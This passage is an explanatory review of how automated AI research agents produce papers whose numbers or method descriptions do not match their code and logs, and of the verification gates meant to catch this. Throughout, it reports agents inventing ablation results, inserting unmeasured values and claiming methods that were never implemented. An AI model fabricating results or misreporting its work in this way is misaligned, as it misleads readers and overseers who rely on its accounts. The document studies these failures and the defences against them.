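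Early versions of Miyai and colleagues' agent wrote the whole paper at once, which made the method section worse. They then had the agent write that section first, using the code for the new method and the starting paper's source text for the old one. They found the result more accurate and consistent, but they give no error counts from before or after either change, so these are the developers' impressions.

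The two remedies for invented ablations were a firmer ban and better-organised summaries, and the summaries proved particularly important. Even with the ban, the agent tended to invent results unless it had enough correct information about the experiments. This is good evidence that missing information was one cause of the inventions. It wasn't the only one, since the final papers still described experiments that never ran.

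Writing from code has a limit because the code can contain options that the experiments didn't use, such as the multi-scale option in the paper on detecting training data. To describe the method correctly, the agent had to work out which parts of the program had produced the results.

### What happened without a number check

AutoResearchClaw provides the closest thing to a controlled test. Its writing prompt includes tables filled only with values from a registry of measured results, and a later check compares the draft's numbers with the same registry. Liu and colleagues removed this verification on ten topics and left the rest of the system in place. They ran each configuration three times per topic and kept the best paper.

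Without verification, the number of papers that scored at least 5 out of 10 rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. A manual audit found no fabrication in the 39 papers from the five configurations that kept verification.

The system's design partly guarantees that clean result, because the system rejects any draft with an unregistered number in its abstract or results. The three bad papers are better evidence about the cause, since they show what the writer does when nothing blocks its drafts. Some of their numbers that are absent from the experimental record may come from calculations that weren't saved, and Liu and colleagues don't report how many there were. The test also seems to have removed the ready-made tables and the later check together, so it can't show which mattered more.

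The registry does nothing for descriptions of the method, on which AutoResearchClaw did worst in the Google audit.

### Claims tied to lines in a log

ScientistOne checks claims both before and after it writes the paper. A language model first drafts an outline from the log, scores, code and notes on the literature, and tags each factual claim with its source. The outline then goes through up to two rounds of checking and rewriting:

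1. Fixed rules confirm that each tagged source exists and that the main score matches the best run.
2. A language model looks for contradictions, overclaiming and unfair comparisons.
3. Another call rewrites the outline, removing or softening claims that lack support.

If too few claims have support at the end, the system stops without writing a paper. Otherwise it writes the paper section by section. Because rewording can introduce new errors, the Claim Verifier then checks the draft against the tags. It compares each number with the tagged log line and up to three lines on either side, allowing for differences in units. A final pass corrects or deletes the claims that fail and removes the tags.

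Meng and colleagues report that 627 of 639 numerical claims in 15 papers (98.1%) matched their tagged source to within 5%. Most of the 12 failures were extraction errors. In one, the verifier treated the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. Meng and colleagues found at most two to four real mismatches among the 12.

The true rate of correct numbers could be lower than 98%. The figure comes from the same verifier that the system uses to correct its drafts, so it isn't an independent audit. The 5% tolerance is also generous. In the made-up example from the first section, the false mean of 84.2 would pass because it is only about 3% above the true mean of 81.7. Because the verifier compares values, not descriptions, it could also pass a baseline's score presented as the new method's if the tag pointed to the baseline's line.

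Even so, a tag is a much stricter check than a search through every file. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested that kind of search, it accepted most unsupported numbers. The re-runs in the Google audit did not rely on the tags, and they also confirmed the main score in all 12 ScientistOne papers they covered.

One of the 15 papers nevertheless described a method that its code did not implement. The paper, on copying data between clouds, presents a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the submitted program is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. The writer had the solver's code, so lack of access to it can't easily explain the error.

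The verifier may have missed this mistake because of how it tests method claims. Meng and colleagues say it cross-checks the method against the code, but according to their detailed description, it measures how much wording a claim shares with the tagged part of the experimental log. ScientistOne itself uses language models to search for solutions, so its log could well contain phrases like those in the paper. DeepScientist made a very similar mistake when it described a fixed program as an evolutionary search.

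ScientistOne failed the method check only on the cloud paper, but other tests by the same Google group found more mismatches in papers from the group's own systems.

### SAGE: diagnosing a failed experiment before writing about it

A complete record helps little if the experiment produced no results. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that tries to repair failed experiments before writing about them. SAGE uses AutoResearchClaw for most other stages, including writing.

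When a run yields no measurements, SAGE tries to repair the code. For other failures, such as a score that has stopped improving, a language model proposes three to five explanations and must cite evidence for each. A separate model call, prompted to be sceptical, labels each explanation as a problem with the method or the experiment's design and rates its severity from 0 to 1.

SAGE then uses a fixed rule to respond to the most severe problem. It accepts the result if the severity is below 0.4, makes a local fix if it is at least 0.4 but below 0.5, revises the method or design if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and abandons the hypothesis or overhauls the experiment if it is 0.8 or higher. If another model classifies the data as valid but the effect as weak, SAGE keeps the hypothesis so that it can report a negative result.

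Ma and colleagues tested SAGE on 12 topics. It obtained real measurements on 11, compared with five for the same pipeline without SAGE's diagnosis, although two of that simpler pipeline's seven failures came from unrelated technical faults. On the remaining topic, SAGE used up its repair attempts and wrote no paper, while the simpler pipeline wrote one with unsupported claims. Better repairs and the option to stop both make a system less likely to substitute something for a missing result.

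In a study of bootstrap confidence intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, SAGE detected a failure in the experiment's software. The program ran and produced numbers, but conditions that were supposed to differ gave bit-for-bit identical outputs. SAGE wrote about how to audit such a study instead of ranking the methods. AutoResearchClaw's number check had let through a similar failure in the paper built on all-zero results.

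Claude Opus 4.8 scored each system's code, results and papers from 0 to 100, without knowing which system had produced them:

| System | Writing code | Running code | Analysing results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 67.5 | 62.5 | 34.6 | 52.0 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 48.2 |
| Same pipeline without diagnosis | 33.3 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 24.8 |

SAGE's lead over AI Scientist-v2 comes entirely from the two code scores. SAGE scored slightly lower on analysing results, the score most relevant to mismatches because it covers whether the paper's numbers and methods agree with the code and results. Ma and colleagues consider that difference too small to be meaningful.

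### A gate that covers only table cells

To guard against false numbers, SAGE gives the writer a list of the measured values it may put in tables before drafting begins, and tells it to leave out a standard deviation if none exists. After drafting, a gate compares each number in a table with the registry of measured values and replaces it with dashes unless it matches to within 1%.

The gate does not check the text around the tables. In a paper on dropout, a way of reducing overfitting in neural networks, the gate blanked a table cell because it found no support for the value, but the text still gives that value, a standard deviation of 0.0002.

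The gate sometimes blanked genuine numbers. In a paper on the bacterium *E. coli*, it blanked a growth rate of 0.4678 per hour that the experiment had measured, and one table highlighted a blank cell as the best result. Ma and colleagues blame poor coordination between the writer and the gate. In another paper, a bug in handling commas damaged 24 genuine values, turning 13,365,000 into "13,---,000", before Ma and colleagues fixed it. Counting blank cells would therefore overstate how many numbers the writer invented.

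Ma and colleagues found a more basic problem in method sections, which sometimes named libraries, models, datasets or statistical tests that the code had not used. One SAGE paper names the synthetic dataset Friedman-1, but the experiment used California housing data. AI Scientist-v2 made similar errors. One of its papers describes a quantum-computing experiment in the library Qiskit with simulated noise, but the code uses another library, PennyLane, and no noise model.

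Ma and colleagues do not count these errors or report whether the writer could read the final code. If SAGE's writer works like AutoResearchClaw's, it may have lacked the information needed to name the right dataset.

### Why methods are harder to check than numbers

In all three systems, mismatches seem to have fallen more for numbers in tables than for descriptions of the method. A table cell has one value, which software can copy from a file or check against it. A sentence about the method may depend on several parts of a program and on the settings of a particular run, so there may be no single log line that corresponds to it. Neither ScientistOne's check on shared wording nor SAGE's table gate makes the harder comparison between a method description and the code and settings behind it.

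But the evidence for this difference is uneven. Jr. AI Scientist and SAGE give no error rates for either kind of claim. For ScientistOne, the 98.1% is a share of individual numbers, while the method check's 14 of 15 is a share of whole papers, and one false claim can make a paper fail. The two rates therefore can't show how much harder it is to describe methods accurately than to report numbers accurately.

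Results from XCIENTIST suggest that method claims can improve too. The system maps each component of a proposed method to code, and separate validators inspect the output before the next stage. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* reports that 4.1% to 8.6% of XCIENTIST's claims about what it had implemented were wrong or unverifiable, depending on the task, compared with 37.5% to 100% for three other systems.

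The audit confirmed a mismatch in one of XCIENTIST's 122 implementation claims and two of the other systems' 114, so the gap again came almost entirely from unverifiable claims. GPT-6-Astra then searched for more evidence on unverifiable claims of every kind, including those about earlier literature. It found mismatches in 34 of 172 from the other systems and one of 26 from XCIENTIST. A better record may therefore be associated with fewer false claims as well as easier checking. The labels are not very reliable, though, since human reviewers with further evidence changed six of the 20 they examined.

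### The missing comparison

The results of these design changes suggest that both pipeline faults and hallucination cause mismatches. Better summaries reduced invented experiments in Jr. AI Scientist, which is consistent with lost information being part of the cause. But Jr. AI Scientist and ScientistOne both produced false method descriptions even though the writer had access to the code. Such mismatches were also common in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, where the same agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Some of these errors may have come from misreading complicated code or not looking at it, rather than from inventing text.

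None of these studies changes only what the writing stage receives and then measures errors in both the reported numbers and the described methods. SAGE's ablation removes parts of its failure diagnosis but keeps the table gate. AutoResearchClaw's ablation removes number verification but does not measure method errors. The XCIENTIST paper acknowledges that its evaluation can't separate the effects of the system's parts, and calls for controlled comparisons over repeated runs.

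An experiment could test this on a set of finished runs, so that the code and results stayed the same. One language model would write several papers about each run under four conditions, working from either a summary or the full record, with or without a check of the draft against the code. The full record would have to include the settings of the run that produced the results. Auditors who did not know the condition would count unsupported numbers and method-code mismatches separately. If the full record alone removed most of the method-code mismatches, the main cause would be information missing from the summary. If the mismatches persisted until the check caught them, the main cause would be how the model reads the record and writes from it.
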